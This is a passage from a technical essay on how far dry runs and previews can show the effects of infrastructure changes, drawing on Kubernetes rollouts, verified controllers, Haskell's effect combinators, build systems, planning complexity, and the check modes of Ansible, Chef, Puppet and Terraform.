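| Controller adds two more new Pods | 8 | 5, none ready | 13 | 8 |
| Two new Pods have become ready, and the controller has replaced two more old ones | 6 | 7, two ready | 13 | 8 |
| Rollout complete | 0 | 10, all ready | 10 | 10 |

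The diff contains only the change from the first row to the last, and only as a declaration. An approver who knows the two percentages can work out the limits, but not the order of events or how long each stage will take. The number of Pods can also exceed 13, because Kubernetes doesn't count Pods that are shutting down, although they still use memory. The lower limit constrains only the rollout, so if a machine running three old Pods fails, fewer than eight may be available.

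With the mistyped image, the rollout would stop at the fourth row. Five new Pods would keep trying to fetch an image that doesn't exist, while eight old ones served the website. Kubernetes marks the rollout as stalled after ten minutes by default, but it doesn't return to the old image unless a person or another program starts a rollback.

A quota can also block a Deployment's Pods after the Deployment passes a dry run. The dry run sends the Deployment through admission, but the Pods go through admission later, when the ReplicaSet controller creates them. In one example in the documentation, the server accepts a Deployment and then refuses one of its Pods because the Pod would exceed the quota. Likewise, if a webhook adds a container to every new Pod, a preview of the Deployment won't show that container.

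Knative is a project that adds serverless applications to Kubernetes. Its *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* sensibly recommends dry runs for checking that a specification is valid and for previewing defaults.

### An autoscaler changes the target

An autoscaler is a controller that adjusts a Deployment's replica count according to load. The engineer's file may also set this count. If the file sets the count to ten and the autoscaler has raised it to fifteen, `kubectl diff` shows a second change, from fifteen back to ten. Applying the file removes five Pods, which the autoscaler may soon add back. The Kubernetes documentation therefore recommends leaving the count out of the file when an autoscaler manages it. The diff then shows only the image change, and the approver has to look elsewhere for the autoscaler's minimum and maximum replica counts.

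The autoscaler can also change the replica count during a rollout. In the documentation's example, a Deployment with 10 replicas allows 3 extra Pods and 2 unavailable ones during an update, and the cluster can't find the new image. The rollout has stopped at 8 old Pods and 5 new ones when the autoscaler raises the replica count to 15. The Deployment controller divides the 5 additional Pods in proportion to the size of each ReplicaSet, adding 3 to the old one and 2 to the new one. The cluster ends up with 11 working Pods and 7 that can't start.

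Those limits are fixed numbers. With the default percentages, the limits would change with the replica count. At 15 replicas, they would be at most 19 Pods in total and at least 12 available. So the 13 and 8 that an approver worked out from the preview hold only while the count stays at ten.

### Arrival without a fixed path

Controllers reconcile the actual state with the desired one over and over, in a loop. In 2024 Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil*, gave a formal definition of what such a loop should achieve. They call it eventually stable reconciliation:

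> for every *d*: □(□desire(*d*) ⇒ ◇□match(*d*))

Here *d* is a description of a desired state, desire(*d*) means that *d* is the current description, and match(*d*) means that the cluster matches *d*. The symbol □ means "now and always afterwards", and ◇ means "now or at some later time". The formula means that if the desired state stops changing, the cluster will eventually match it and stay that way.

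The formula sets no deadline and doesn't constrain the states along the way. A controller that deleted all ten old Pods before starting a new one would satisfy it, and so would one that kept eight available. If an autoscaler and an engineer overwrote each other's replica count forever, the formula's condition would never hold, so the formula would be true whatever the controller did.

Even reaching the desired state eventually depends on assumptions about the rest of the cluster. Sun and colleagues assume that controllers may crash and requests may fail any number of times, but that these faults eventually stop. They also assume that an action that remains possible eventually happens, and that certain built-in controllers eventually stop competing for the same object. These assumptions are reasonable, but nobody can use them to calculate a time by which the new image will be running.

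*KUBEDIRECT* (2026), which adapts Kubernetes for serverless computing, guarantees under a similar condition that the cluster will eventually run the desired number of Pods. The controllers must all be connected again and again, each time for long enough to pass messages from one end of the chain to the other.

### What proofs and tests found

Some controllers never reach the declared state. Sun and colleagues give an example in which a controller sets up ZooKeeper, which coordinates other programs. The controller must create a network service, then a configuration, then the application. Its code checks whether the network service exists and, if it doesn't, creates both the service and the configuration. If the controller crashes after creating only the service, it finds the service when it restarts, skips both steps, and never creates the configuration. A dry run of the ZooKeeper declaration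 would look the same with or without this bug.

Testers have found many bugs of this kind. *Sieve*, the tool in *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022), disturbs a controller's view of the cluster in ways that the controller should tolerate, then compares the result with that of an undisturbed run. It found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers, of which developers had confirmed 35 and fixed 22 by publication. Sun and colleagues reviewed the bugs found by Sieve and a second testing tool, Acto. In 70 of them (69%), across 16 controllers, the controller never reached the desired state. That percentage isn't an estimate of how often controllers fail in ordinary use.

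Anvil is a framework for writing controllers with proofs that a computer can check. Sun and colleagues used it to build controllers for ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the logging service FluentBit, and proved eventually stable reconciliation for all three. The controllers contain 3,940 lines of executable code and 23,975 lines of proof, and each took about two and a half person-months. The proofs cover both the code and an abstract model of it.

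Trying to prove the controllers correct exposed bugs in them. An early version of the ZooKeeper controller could get stuck if it crashed while changing the number of servers. The researchers' reference, a widely used controller, had a similar bug that extensive fault-injection tests had missed. In the RabbitMQ controller, a naming rule gave two clusters the same network service, so each cluster's declaration kept undoing the other's.

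The researchers then tested the finished controllers and found no bugs in 854 crash tests and one in 993 functional tests. The ZooKeeper controller stopped making progress when a bad configuration left ZooKeeper running but unable to accept writes. The proof had relied on a hand-written description of ZooKeeper's interface that didn't cover this case.

A guarantee about the steps a controller takes to reach the desired state needs its own proof. Reducing the number of RabbitMQ servers can lose data, so Sun and colleagues also proved that their controller never reduces it. The first version of the controller could do so if Kubernetes was slow to clean up after a deleted cluster, and they found this flaw only while working on the proof.

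These proofs don't cover the rollout of the website, which depends on Kubernetes' built-in controllers. The Anvil project's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, says the team is now verifying built-in controllers, among others. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2024) checks how several controllers behave together. It uses simplified models of the controllers and searches through every order in which the controllers' actions and outside events could occur. This can reveal conflicts that a proof about one controller would miss, but the models cover the controllers' high-level logic and not their source code. The number of possible states also grows very quickly with the size of the cluster.

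More recent studies suggest that the problems persist. *Garen* (2026) examines 51 bugs in which Kubernetes controllers worked from inconsistent views of the cluster. Many of the bugs remain unresolved, and maintainers often rejected proposed fixes because they would break compatibility or slow the system down. Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchers?*, analyse 412 real-world failures of thirteen operators, the controllers that manage particular applications. They note that operators largely prevent human mistakes, but the applications now depend on the operators' reliability.

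## Why can effects not be listed in advance when each step depends on the last result?

The Deployment file already contained the whole change before the engineer ran `kubectl diff`. A script often doesn't contain the whole change, because a later step can depend on what an earlier step returned. How many of the script's effects anyone can list in advance depends on how the later step uses the earlier result.

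The most exact account of this comes from functional programming. Languages such as Haskell keep ordinary calculation apart from *effects*, which are a program's dealings with the world outside it, such as reading a file, deleting one or sending a request. Haskell programmers have three main ways of combining steps that have effects:

- In an *applicative* combination, the programmer settles every step beforehand.
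- In a *selective* combination, the programmer declares every possible step, and the results choose among them.
- In a *monadic* combination, the programmer supplies a function that takes the result of one step and returns the next step.

### The types of the three combinations

Let `F A` stand for a step that may have effects and that produces a result of type `A` when it runs. Reading how full a disk is has the type `F Number`, and reading a file has the type `F Text`. An arrow, as in `A → B`, stands for an ordinary function, which turns an `A` into a `B` and has no effects. Each combination takes two parts and gives a larger step:

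| Combination | First part | Second part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicative | `F (A → B)` | `F A` | `F B` |
| Selective | `F (A or B)` | `F (A → B)` | `F B` |
| Monadic | `F A` | `A → F B` | `F B` |

The applicative combination runs both parts. One produces a function and the other produces its input. For example, to add up the free space on two disks, the first part reads one disk and produces the function "add 40 gigabytes", and the second reads the other disk and produces 60. Applying the function gives 100.

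In the selective combination, the first part produces either an unfinished value of type `A` or a finished one of type `B`. The second part produces a function that turns an `A` into a `B`, so the computer must run it if the value is unfinished and may skip it otherwise. Mokhov, Lukyanov and colleagues devised this operation in *Selective Applicative Functors* (2019) so that programs could include conditions and a tool could still examine their effects before running them.

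In the monadic combination, the computer runs the first part, gives the result to the function, and runs whatever step the function returns.

Both parts of an applicative or selective combination are steps that exist before either has run, so a program can list their effects in advance. The second part of a monadic combination is a function that takes an `A` and returns the next step. The real `A` comes only from running the first part. A tool could call the function with a made-up `A`, but this would produce the next step for that value only. Mokhov and colleagues conclude that to find all the effects of such a computation, "we can only run it".

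In *Free Applicative Functors*, Capriotti and Kaposi (2014) consider a very simple preview, a function called `count` that returns the number of web requests a program will make. Their test program changes the email address on every post of a blog by requesting the list of posts and then sending one update for each. It makes four requests if the blog has three posts and 501 if it has 500. Because the number depends on the blog, `count` cannot determine it from the program alone.

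For applicative programs, `count` takes two lines. It returns 0 for a plain value and 1 plus the count of the rest for a step followed by other steps. But the programmer must know every address and the content of every request in advance. As Capriotti and Kaposi point out, an applicative program can't copy data from one server to another, because what it sends can't depend on what it has read.

### A disk-cleaning script in each form

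Suppose an administrator wants to keep a server's disk from filling up. Here are three possible scripts, in simplified notation:

```
always-delete:   both(readUsage, deleteLog)
threshold:       when(usageAbove80, deleteLog)
command-file:    then(readFile, text → run(text))
```

The always-delete script is applicative. It records how full the disk is and deletes an old log regardless of the number. The threshold script is selective. Its step `usageAbove80` reads the disk and returns yes or no. A yes counts as an unfinished value, so the deletion must run, and a no counts as a finished one. The command-file script is monadic. It reads a file that a colleague maintains and runs whatever command the file contains.

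An analysis program can list a script's effects without causing any by replacing each step with a note of its name and then combining the notes. For `both`, it joins the two notes. For `when`, keeping both notes gives an over-approximation, the list of effects that might occur, while dropping the second gives an under-approximation, the list of effects certain to occur. Mokhov's Haskell library for selective programs has a function for each, and *Control.Selective.Free* describes them as collecting "all possible effects" and "all necessary effects". For `then`, the analysis program can't get past the first note, because a note contains no text to pass to the function that determines the next step.

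| Script | Certain to occur | Might occur |
|---|---|---|
| Always-delete | read usage, delete log | read usage, delete log |
| Threshold | read usage | read usage, delete log |
| Command-file | read file | read file, then anything the script's account may do |

These lists assume that no step fails. If *E* is the set of effects in an actual run, *U* the under-approximation and *O* the over-approximation, then

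> *U* ⊆ *E* ⊆ *O*

and the preview lists the effects exactly when *U* = *O*. This holds for the always-delete script. For the threshold script, the two lists differ by one deletion, and an approver can easily consider both cases.

For the command-file script, the bounds are useless because the file might contain a command to delete the log, email the customer database to a stranger, or download and run more commands. An approver who reads "anything this account may do" learns the account's permissions but nothing about this run. The script resembles an operation called `join`, of type `F (F A) → F A`, which runs a step whose result is itself a step and then runs that one too. Mokhov (2024) writes in *selective* that selective programs cannot perform `join`, which still requires monads.

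Even when both lists are short, they can omit something an approver would want to know. Suppose a script tests backup A, then deletes backup B if A is sound and deletes A otherwise. The over-approximation contains both deletions, and the under-approximation contains only the test. Every run deletes exactly one backup, but an approver who sees only these lists can't rule out a run that deletes both or neither.

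### Reading early

A tool can often narrow the bounds on the effects by reading the current state first, as Terraform does. If the disk is 85% full now, the tool can report that the threshold script would delete the log. It can also open the command file and show the command inside, or fetch the list of blog posts and list every update.

Like Terraform's plans, these previews can be out of date by the time the script runs. Li and Weirich (2022), in *Program Adverbs and Tlön Embeddings*, illustrate the problem with a small circuit language in which each variable is a reading from an outside device. They want to leave open whether "*x* and *x*" is equivalent to "*x*", because the device might change between the two readings.

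A preview tool can safely get a step's result early only if the step just reads data. If a script orders a new server and then follows the instructions in the provider's reply, the tool can't learn those instructions without ordering the server. With a chain of such steps, it would have to carry out nearly the whole job to preview the last one.

### Passing on a value without choosing a step

Many scripts pass along an earlier result as data without using it to choose the next step. In *Freer Arrows and Why You Need Them in Haskell*, VanDomelen, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a program that reads a text from one web address and posts it to another. A reader can see from the code that it makes one request of each kind. But if the programmer has combined the requests monadically, a Haskell function can't count them, because it can't look inside the function that receives the text. A careful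 reader of the source code might therefore predict effects that the types prevent a program from listing.

Their remedy is a structure called an arrow, which includes the types of both a step's input and its result. One step's result can feed into the next, while the list of steps stays fixed and countable. Terraform's plan for the database and its DNS record has much the same structure. It loses that structure when the addresses also determine the number of records, and stable versions of Terraform refuse to plan that case.

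VanDomelen and colleagues also have a variant with conditions. Loops are harder. If the number of repetitions is known beforehand, the programmer can write them all out. Otherwise, an analysis can cover the body of the loop and the parts before and after it, but not the whole program. For a script that keeps deleting the oldest log until the disk is less than 80% full, a preview could therefore show what one round does but not how many rounds there will be.

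### Make, Excel and Shake

The same division exists in build systems, which turn source files into finished programs and redo only the work that a change requires. To do this, a build system needs to know each file's dependencies, the other files that go into it. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) classifies build systems partly by whether these dependencies are static, so that the tool can list them before building anything, or dynamic, so that it discovers some only during the build.

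Make has static dependencies. In one example, the program `main.exe` depends on two intermediate files, `util.o` and `main.o`, which each depend on certain source files. All these dependencies are listed in the makefile. If a programmer edits `main.c`, anyone can tell from the makefile that Make will rebuild `main.o` and `main.exe` but not `util.o`.

Spreadsheets are build systems too, on this view, and a single Excel sheet can contain all three forms:

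| Formula | Form | Cells it may need |
|---|---|---|
| `A1 + A2` | applicative | A1 and A2 |
| `IF(C1=1, B2, A2)` | selective | C1, and either B2 or A2 |
| `INDIRECT("A" & C1)` | monadic | C1, and whichever cell in column A the value of C1 names |

For applicative formulas, Mokhov and colleagues extract the dependencies with the replacement method described above. They run the formula with a stand-in that records the name of each cell and returns no number, so no arithmetic takes place. This method can't work for monadic formulas, so they run those on real values and record which cells are fetched. Running the `IF` formula, written monadically, shows that it used C1 and B2 when C1 was 1, and C1 and A2 when C1 was 2.

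The `IF` formula also shows that an over-approximation can include a cycle that never occurs. Suppose the formula is in cell B1, and B2 contains `IF(C1=1, A1, B1)`. B1 needs B2 only when C1 is 1, and B2 needs B1 only when it isn't, so the two cells never need each other at the same time. Make would be unable to put them in order, because it would have to count both possible dependencies. Excel can do so because it finds the order while calculating.

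Mitchell designed the build system Shake to handle dynamic dependencies, which are discovered during the build. One rule in the paper builds an archive, `release.tar`, from the files listed in `release.txt`. Shake generates that list during the build, so it may not exist at the start. The rule requests `release.txt`, reads it, requests every file it names, and packs them. Makefiles can't express this, so programmers resort to building in phases, much as Terraform users apply in stages. Shake saves the dependencies it found in the last build and uses them to decide what to redo. They predict the next build well, but not with certainty. If someone has since added a README to the list of documents, Shake discovers the new dependency only when the build reaches it.

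Mitchell (2014), in *Applicative vs Monadic build systems*, found that real build tools don't divide neatly into those whose work can be listed in advance, as Make's seems to be, and those whose work can't, like Shake's. He considered a rule that reads a file, takes the contents as the name of another file, and fetches that one. Every build system in his comparison could do this, including several with static dependencies, provided that the build didn't produce the first file. Make can get around its limits in at least two ways. A makefile can insert the output of a shell command among its own rules, and it can include further rules that the build has generated. "It seems every 'applicative' build system contains some mechanism for extending its power," Mitchell wrote. A commenter on his post noted that these features are extensions to the official standard for Make, so the standard version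 probably is applicative.

A more recent overview, jyn's *what is a build system, anyway?*, also says that very few build systems are purely applicative and that almost all have an escape hatch. It counts Bazel, Google's build system, as applicative only if Bazel's built-in rules are left out. Designers evidently start from a static model because it lets them list and order the work, and then find that some users need builds like the `release.txt` example. Terraform's experimental deferred actions address the same problem. An approver therefore can't tell from a tool's general design whether a preview is complete. Someone has to check whether the particular makefile or configuration uses the escape hatch.

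### Counting the branches

The number of ways a script can go grows much faster than the number of things it can do. Suppose the threshold script covers ten disks, each with its own log. It makes ten yes-or-no observations and may delete any of ten logs. In general, *k* yes-or-no observations allow up to

> 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^*k*

different paths, which is 1,024 for ten disks and 1,048,576 for twenty. Nobody will read a thousand separate plans, but the over-approximation for ten disks has only 20 entries, ten readings and ten possible deletions. An approver who is content with any combination of the deletions can approve them all at once. If some combinations are dangerous, as with the two backups, the approver needs to know about the paths as well.

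The list stays short here because the script handles every disk the same way, regardless of the results for the others. It grows quickly if each result of a yes-or-no check leads to a different next check and each path ends in its own action. A script that runs ten such checks on every path contains 1,023 checks and 1,024 actions, so its over-approximation must list all 1,024 actions.

An observation with more than two possible values creates a branch for each value. *Control.Selective* describes `bindS`, an operation in Mokhov's library, as a restricted version of the monadic combination. Both accept a function from results to next steps, but `bindS` requires that the program be able to enumerate every possible result, so an analysis can try them all. For a disk reading in whole percentages, the analysis would call the function 101 times.

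Trying every possible value is infeasible when the value is text. ASCII has 95 printable characters, so there are 95^100, or about 6 × 10^197, different texts of exactly 100 characters, and infinitely many texts if the length is unlimited.

Whether a program's effects can be listed in advance depends, however, on how it uses the text it reads. Mokhov and colleagues begin with a program that reads a line and prints "pong" if the line is "ping". In the monadic version, the line is passed to a function that returns the next step, so an analysis can't determine the possible effects before the program runs. They rewrite the program to compare the line with "ping" first and choose the next step using only the yes-or-no result. It behaves as before, but an analysis can now show that it reads a line and prints at most one word. The command-file script can't be rewritten this way without changing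 its behaviour, because it uses the whole text. An administrator could replace it with a script that recognizes three permitted commands and ignores everything else. That script has a short over-approximation, but the colleague couldn't use it to run a fourth command.

A step-by-step AI agent combines its steps monadically, with the language model as the function that maps each result to the next call. The agent's tools still give an over-approximation of its effects, which is any number of calls to any of the tools with any arguments. This is informative if the tools can only look up train times, but if one of them runs shell commands, it is as uninformative as it is for the command-file script.

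### The difficulty of planning every branch beforehand

One response is to work out all the branches before the run starts, which for an agent would mean writing a fixed program. Researchers in automated planning have studied how hard it is to find such a program. They describe the world as a list of true-or-false conditions, and each action by the conditions that must hold before it (preconditions) and those that hold after it (postconditions). A planner has to decide whether any plan leads from the starting state to the goal.

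In the simplest setting, the planner knows the starting state and every action has one predictable outcome, so the plan is a fixed sequence of actions and the planner doesn't need to observe anything along the way. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that even then, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time.

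The difficulty comes from the length of plans. With *n* conditions there are 2^*n* possible states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Thirty conditions give 1,073,741,824 states. Bylander describes a procedure that saves memory by trying every state as the midpoint of the plan. It checks whether the first half is possible, then the second, and splits each half again the same way. Thirty conditions take about thirty levels of splitting, so the computer stores only a few dozen states at a time, but it may have to try an enormous number of midpoints.

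Limiting actions to simple ones doesn't make the problem much easier. It remains PSPACE-complete if each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. With one of each, it is still NP-hard, so no fast method is known for all cases. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues were still working to determine the exact complexity of this case in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026).

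If the starting state or the outcome of an action is uncertain, the difficulty depends on what the plan can observe as it runs. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, completed the picture for plans that must succeed with certainty:

| Start and outcomes | What the plan can observe | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Known | nothing, and it has no need to | PSPACE-complete |
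| Uncertain | the full state | EXP-hard (at least exponential time) |
| Uncertain | nothing | EXPSPACE-hard (at least exponential memory) |
| Uncertain | part of the state | 2-EXP-complete (doubly exponential time) |

Planning is harder with partial observation than with none. Without observation, a plan is a single sequence of actions that has to work in every possible case. With partial observation, a plan can branch, so it may succeed where no single sequence would, but the planner has to consider every branch and track the set of states the world might be in along each one. Five true-or-false conditions give 32 states and 4,294,967,295 possible non-empty sets of them. An agent that reads log files to find out why a payment page is broken faces this problem, because the logs reveal only part of the server's state.

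These results apply only to the worst case of searching for a plan. Practical planners use rules of thumb that often work, and an agent's user may accept a plan that will probably succeed. The results also don't imply that a plan someone has already written is hard to preview. If the starting state is known and the actions are predictable, a computer can step through the plan and report the state after each action.

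They do help explain why declarative tools are quick. Terraform doesn't search through sequences of actions, because it gets the operations by comparing states and their order from references in the configuration. Bylander also found some easy planning problems, one of which covers a slightly modified version of the classic puzzle of rearranging stacks of blocks. A planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. The infrastructure equivalent is destroying and recreating everything, which is easy to plan but rarely acceptable.

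If the number of objects has no limit, there may be no general method for working out whether a plan exists. *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) sets out the conditions under which planning is decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches a correct yes or no. Bylander reports that, by their analysis, planning is undecidable only if the number of constants, the names for individual objects, is infinite. A resource model with a fixed set of objects avoids this problem, but an agent that can keep creating files under new names does not, at least in theory.

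### What Rice's theorem rules out

A separate obstacle affects programs in any general-purpose language, including programs that observe nothing. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of input-output behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

The theorem concerns inputs and outputs, but a short argument gives the same result for an effect such as deleting a log. Take any program *P* that leaves the log alone, and write a script that runs *P* and then deletes the log. The script deletes the log if and only if *P* finishes. An algorithm that could always determine whether a script will delete the log could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

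So nobody can build a tool that takes an arbitrary script and always returns the exact list of its effects. Some individual scripts are still easy to analyze. For example, a one-line proof shows that the always-delete script will delete the log. A tool can also give cautious answers, reporting "may delete the log" for every script that contains a command to do so. It will sometimes flag a command that never runs, but it won't miss a deletion as long as it recognizes every command that could cause one. Designers can also restrict the language so that scripts consist only of applicative and selective combinations of a finite number of known steps, in which case a tool can always compute both bounds.

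With Amazon's CDK, the engineer runs the code to produce a template before CloudFormation computes the preview. Nobody has to predict the template from the code, which no tool could do for every possible program because of Rice's theorem.

An agent's actions can't be previewed mainly because they can depend on information that isn't available yet, which is a simpler reason than Rice's theorem, the one sometimes given. The command-file script is a trivial program that reads a file and runs its contents. If the colleague writes the command an hour after the approval, no analysis of the script could have supplied it for the preview.

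## What do the dry-run modes of imperative tools show?

Many tools that run steps in order have a dry-run mode, even though nobody can list every script's effects in advance. Ansible's check mode goes through a playbook task by task on the real machines, and each module reports the change it would make without making it.

The value of an Ansible dry run (check mode) depends on the module. According to Ansible's *Validating tasks*, modules that don't support check mode "report nothing and do nothing". Ansible marks their tasks as skipped, just as it marks tasks whose condition is false, so an approver who sees a skipped task may not know whether the real run will skip it too.

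Ansible's documentation lists full check mode support for `apt`, the module that installs packages on Debian and Ubuntu. It lists only partial support for the module that runs arbitrary commands, because a command "is arbitrary and cannot be subject to the check mode semantics".

### A playbook with four tasks

Suppose a playbook installs the web server nginx, reads the version of the company's website from a file, replaces the site's settings if the version is 1, and restarts nginx:

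```
- name: Install nginx
  ansible.builtin.apt:
    name: nginx
    state: present

- name: Read the site version
  ansible.builtin.command: cat /srv/site/VERSION
  register: site

- name: Replace the old settings
  ansible.builtin.template:
    src: settings.conf
    dest: /srv/site/settings.conf
  when: site.stdout == "1"

- name: Restart nginx
  ansible.builtin.systemd_service:
    name: nginx
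    state: restarted
```

If the version file contains 1 and the settings are out of date, the dry run and the real run compare like this:

| Task | No nginx yet: dry run | No nginx yet: real run | nginx installed: dry run | nginx installed: real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install nginx | would install it | installs it | no change | no change |
| Read the version | skipped | reads "1" | skipped | reads "1" |
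| Replace the settings | skipped | replaces them | skipped | replaces them |
| Restart nginx | error, no such service | restarts it | would restart it | restarts it |

On the server without nginx, the dry run stops with an error at the last task, which would have succeeded in a real run. The first task reported an installation without performing it, so there is no service to restart. Kubernetes has the same problem when one dry run simulates creating a namespace that the next dry run needs. Ansible's error is deliberate, and *main.yml*, a file of tests for the service module, checks that the module fails in check mode if it can't find the service. This catches misspelled names, but it also rejects correct playbooks. Red Hat had the same problem with its firewall role, a reusable set of Ansible tasks. If a service is missing in check mode, the role now prints a warning instead of failing.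 According to Red Hat, the warning prompts the user to confirm that an earlier playbook defines the service.

The dry run on the other server is more likely to mislead an approver, because it finishes normally but lists one change where the real run makes two. It misses a change because Ansible's command module (source code in *command.py*) doesn't run `cat` in check mode. The module instead returns empty text and exit code 0, which normally means that a command succeeded. Ansible then compares the empty text with "1" and skips the settings.

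Ansible's guide warns that check mode gives no output for tasks whose conditions use earlier results. The code shows that it can also give wrong output. If the condition were `site.stdout != "2"`, the empty text would satisfy it, and Ansible would report a change to the settings even on a server that already has version 2. A condition requiring exit code 0 would always hold. A check-mode report can therefore omit changes that the real run would make and include changes that the real run would not make.

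The restart line is correct but uninformative. According to Ansible's *systemd.py*, the service module in check mode reads the service's status and reports a change without restarting anything. It gives the same report if nginx has stopped and only needs starting, and it doesn't test whether nginx can start with the new settings. A task can also make systemd, the Linux program that manages services, reread its service files. The module skips that step in a dry run and doesn't count it as a change in a real run, so it appears in neither report.

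### Running the harmless commands for real

Ansible's users ran into the missing results early. In *variables in "--check" mode*, Petrivelli (2014) described setting default values for missing results by hand and suggested that check mode ignore any condition that depends on one. Another user, Tomasz Kontusz, replied that ignoring these conditions would be confusing and would break existing playbooks. Michael DeHaan, who created Ansible, also ruled it out, calling check mode "kind of a configuration management thing" that can get difficult when a deployment proceeds step by step.

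DeHaan recommended a setting, now written `check_mode: false`, that makes a task run even during a dry run. With this setting on the second task, the dry run executes `cat`, gets "1", and correctly reports that the third task would replace the settings. This is safe because `cat` only reads. But Ansible can't check that a command only reads, and it will run any task marked this way. The setting wouldn't help if the version file came with a package that the first task installs, because the file wouldn't exist yet during the dry run.

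Kontusz thought the only real solution was to split tasks into those that probe the system and those that change it. His example uses one command to list a build server's plugins and another to install each missing plugin. The first command is set to always run, even in a dry run. Otherwise, the list of installed plugins would be empty, and every plugin would appear to be missing.

Ansible playbooks could already describe a command's effect so that the command wouldn't run needlessly. Check mode later began to use that description too. If a task includes `creates: /path/to/database`, the module looks for that file and, only if it is missing, reports that the command would run. The commit message for Ansible's *Enable check_mode in command module (#40428)* explains that the module "needs something to base the heuristic off". The `creates` line in effect declares a small desired state, that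 the file exists, which Ansible can compare with the current state. Ansible still can't predict the command's other effects, or whether the command will create the file.

### Chef, Puppet and PowerShell

Chef's why-run mode deals with missing results by making assumptions. If it can't find the command that would check a service's status, it assumes that an earlier step would have installed the command and that the service isn't running. This avoids the error in the Ansible example, but a service that is missing because of a mistake can look like one that an earlier step would have installed. Chef's documentation acknowledges the main criticism of the mode, which is that it can't replace a test environment and is more useful the closer a machine already is to its desired state. Its report is therefore least reliable for a new machine, where the most is about to change.

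Why-run also executes some code. Chef recipes are Ruby programs, and any Ruby outside the resource declarations runs while Chef assembles the list of resources. Chef also runs guards, the commands that decide whether a resource needs attention, and assumes they don't change anything.

Previewing changes is easier for Puppet's noop mode because Puppet compiles a complete catalog of resources before it changes anything. It compiles the catalog using facts about the machine, such as its operating system, which settles all the conditions in the Puppet code. Noop can then check every resource in the catalog against the machine. It works less well where one change triggers another. If a new settings file should cause a service to restart, noop logs that it would have triggered the restart but doesn't trigger it. For an `exec` resource, which runs a shell command, noop can report that the command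 would run but not what the command would do.

PowerShell, Microsoft's language for administering systems, leaves the preview to each command. `Remove-Item *.log -WhatIf` prints one line for each file it would delete. The command works out the real list of files and stops before each deletion, so the preview is very good for a single command. Across a whole script, it has the same weakness as check mode. Suppose a script writes a list of unused accounts to a file, reads the file back, and disables those accounts. With `-WhatIf` on throughout, PowerShell doesn't write the list. The script then fails because the file is missing or, worse, reads yesterday's list and previews the wrong accounts. The setting also doesn't affect programs from outside PowerShell, which run for real.

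In all of these tools, the dry run evaluates each step against the machine's current state, without the changes that earlier steps would have made. Terraform avoids this within its model by passing planned values, including unknown ones, from each resource to those that depend on it.

### Terraform's own imperative parts

Terraform can't preview the effects of scripts exactly. Terraform's *planning behaviors*, a design document, states the principle that anything with side effects visible outside Terraform should go through a plan and an apply, but it acknowledges some historical exceptions.

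Provisioners don't fit the principle well. A provisioner is a script or file transfer that an engineer attaches to a resource, usually to set up a new server. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* tells users to try every alternative first, because Terraform can't predictably model what provisioners do. OpenTofu is an open-source fork of Terraform, and its *Provisioners* explains that this is because they "can in principle take any action".

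This gap in the model has practical consequences when a provisioner fails. Suppose a setup script fails at its last line. Terraform has no record of what the script had already done, so it marks the server as tainted, and the next apply destroys the server and builds a new one. With an ordinary resource, Terraform could read the attributes and correct the ones that were wrong.

Provisioners can also fail to run when an engineer expects them to. An engineer might attach a script that removes a server from a monitoring service just before Terraform deletes the server. If the engineer later deletes the server's whole block from the configuration, the script is deleted with it, so Terraform deletes the server without running the script.

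HashiCorp (2025) introduced a more orderly alternative, called actions, in Terraform 1.14 on November 19. An action is an operation that a provider's developers have defined in advance, such as calling a function in Amazon's cloud or clearing a cache. HashiCorp's *Terraform actions* also lists sending alerts and power-cycling virtual machines. Terraform needed something new for operations like a power cycle because the machine has the same size, image and network before and after, so comparing the two states reveals no change to make.

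A Terraform plan lists the actions that Terraform will invoke. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Invoke actions with Terraform*, an action calls a function that puts a message on a queue. The plan's summary ends with "Actions: 1 to invoke", and the details include the function's name and the exact text that Terraform will send to it. The action's entry doesn't mention the queue, so an approver would have to read the function's code to learn about the message.

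The tutorial's confirmation prompt does not help. When the engineer invokes the action directly, Terraform displays a message that it will write any changes to the state "without modifying real infrastructure", followed by "There is no undo." The first statement could easily reassure someone who is about to trigger an irreversible effect.

HashiCorp's *Implement actions* explains why the plan contains so little. During planning, Terraform calls the provider's code for the action, which can check the request against the cloud and return warnings or errors. The action can't affect the plan in any other way. Because it can't propose changes to any resource, Terraform has no planned values to compare with the outcome. A careful developer could have the action print a warning about its effects, but Terraform wouldn't check the actual effects against that warning. HashiCorp intends to let actions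 propose changes in future, but the notes for version 1.17, which Releasebot has collected up to November 11, 2026, don't mention this.

Actions also return no data that other parts of the configuration can use. This limits what engineers can do with them, but because no later step can depend on an action's output, Terraform can order actions before running any of them. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* describes how to attach an ordered list of actions to an event, such as the creation or update of a resource, with an optional condition. In version 1.16, HashiCorp (2026) added events before and after a deletion, and allowed engineers to choose whether a failed action stops the run, lets it continue, or marks the resource for replacement.

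HashiCorp notes that an action set to run after updates will also run when Terraform updates a resource to undo drift. If the action emails customers, it could unexpectedly email them again when Terraform undoes a colleague's manual change to a server, even though nobody edited the configuration.

Canonical took a different approach in its Terraform provider for Juju, a tool for deploying and operating applications. Juju has its own actions, such as a pre-upgrade check. According to Canonical's *Manage actions*, the provider treats running an action as creating a resource. The action's output becomes a computed attribute, which other resources can use once the action has finished. The drawback is that Terraform then treats an event as an object. The plan can show that the check will run and that its output will exist, but it still can't show the action's effects.

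### Pulumi previews a program by running it

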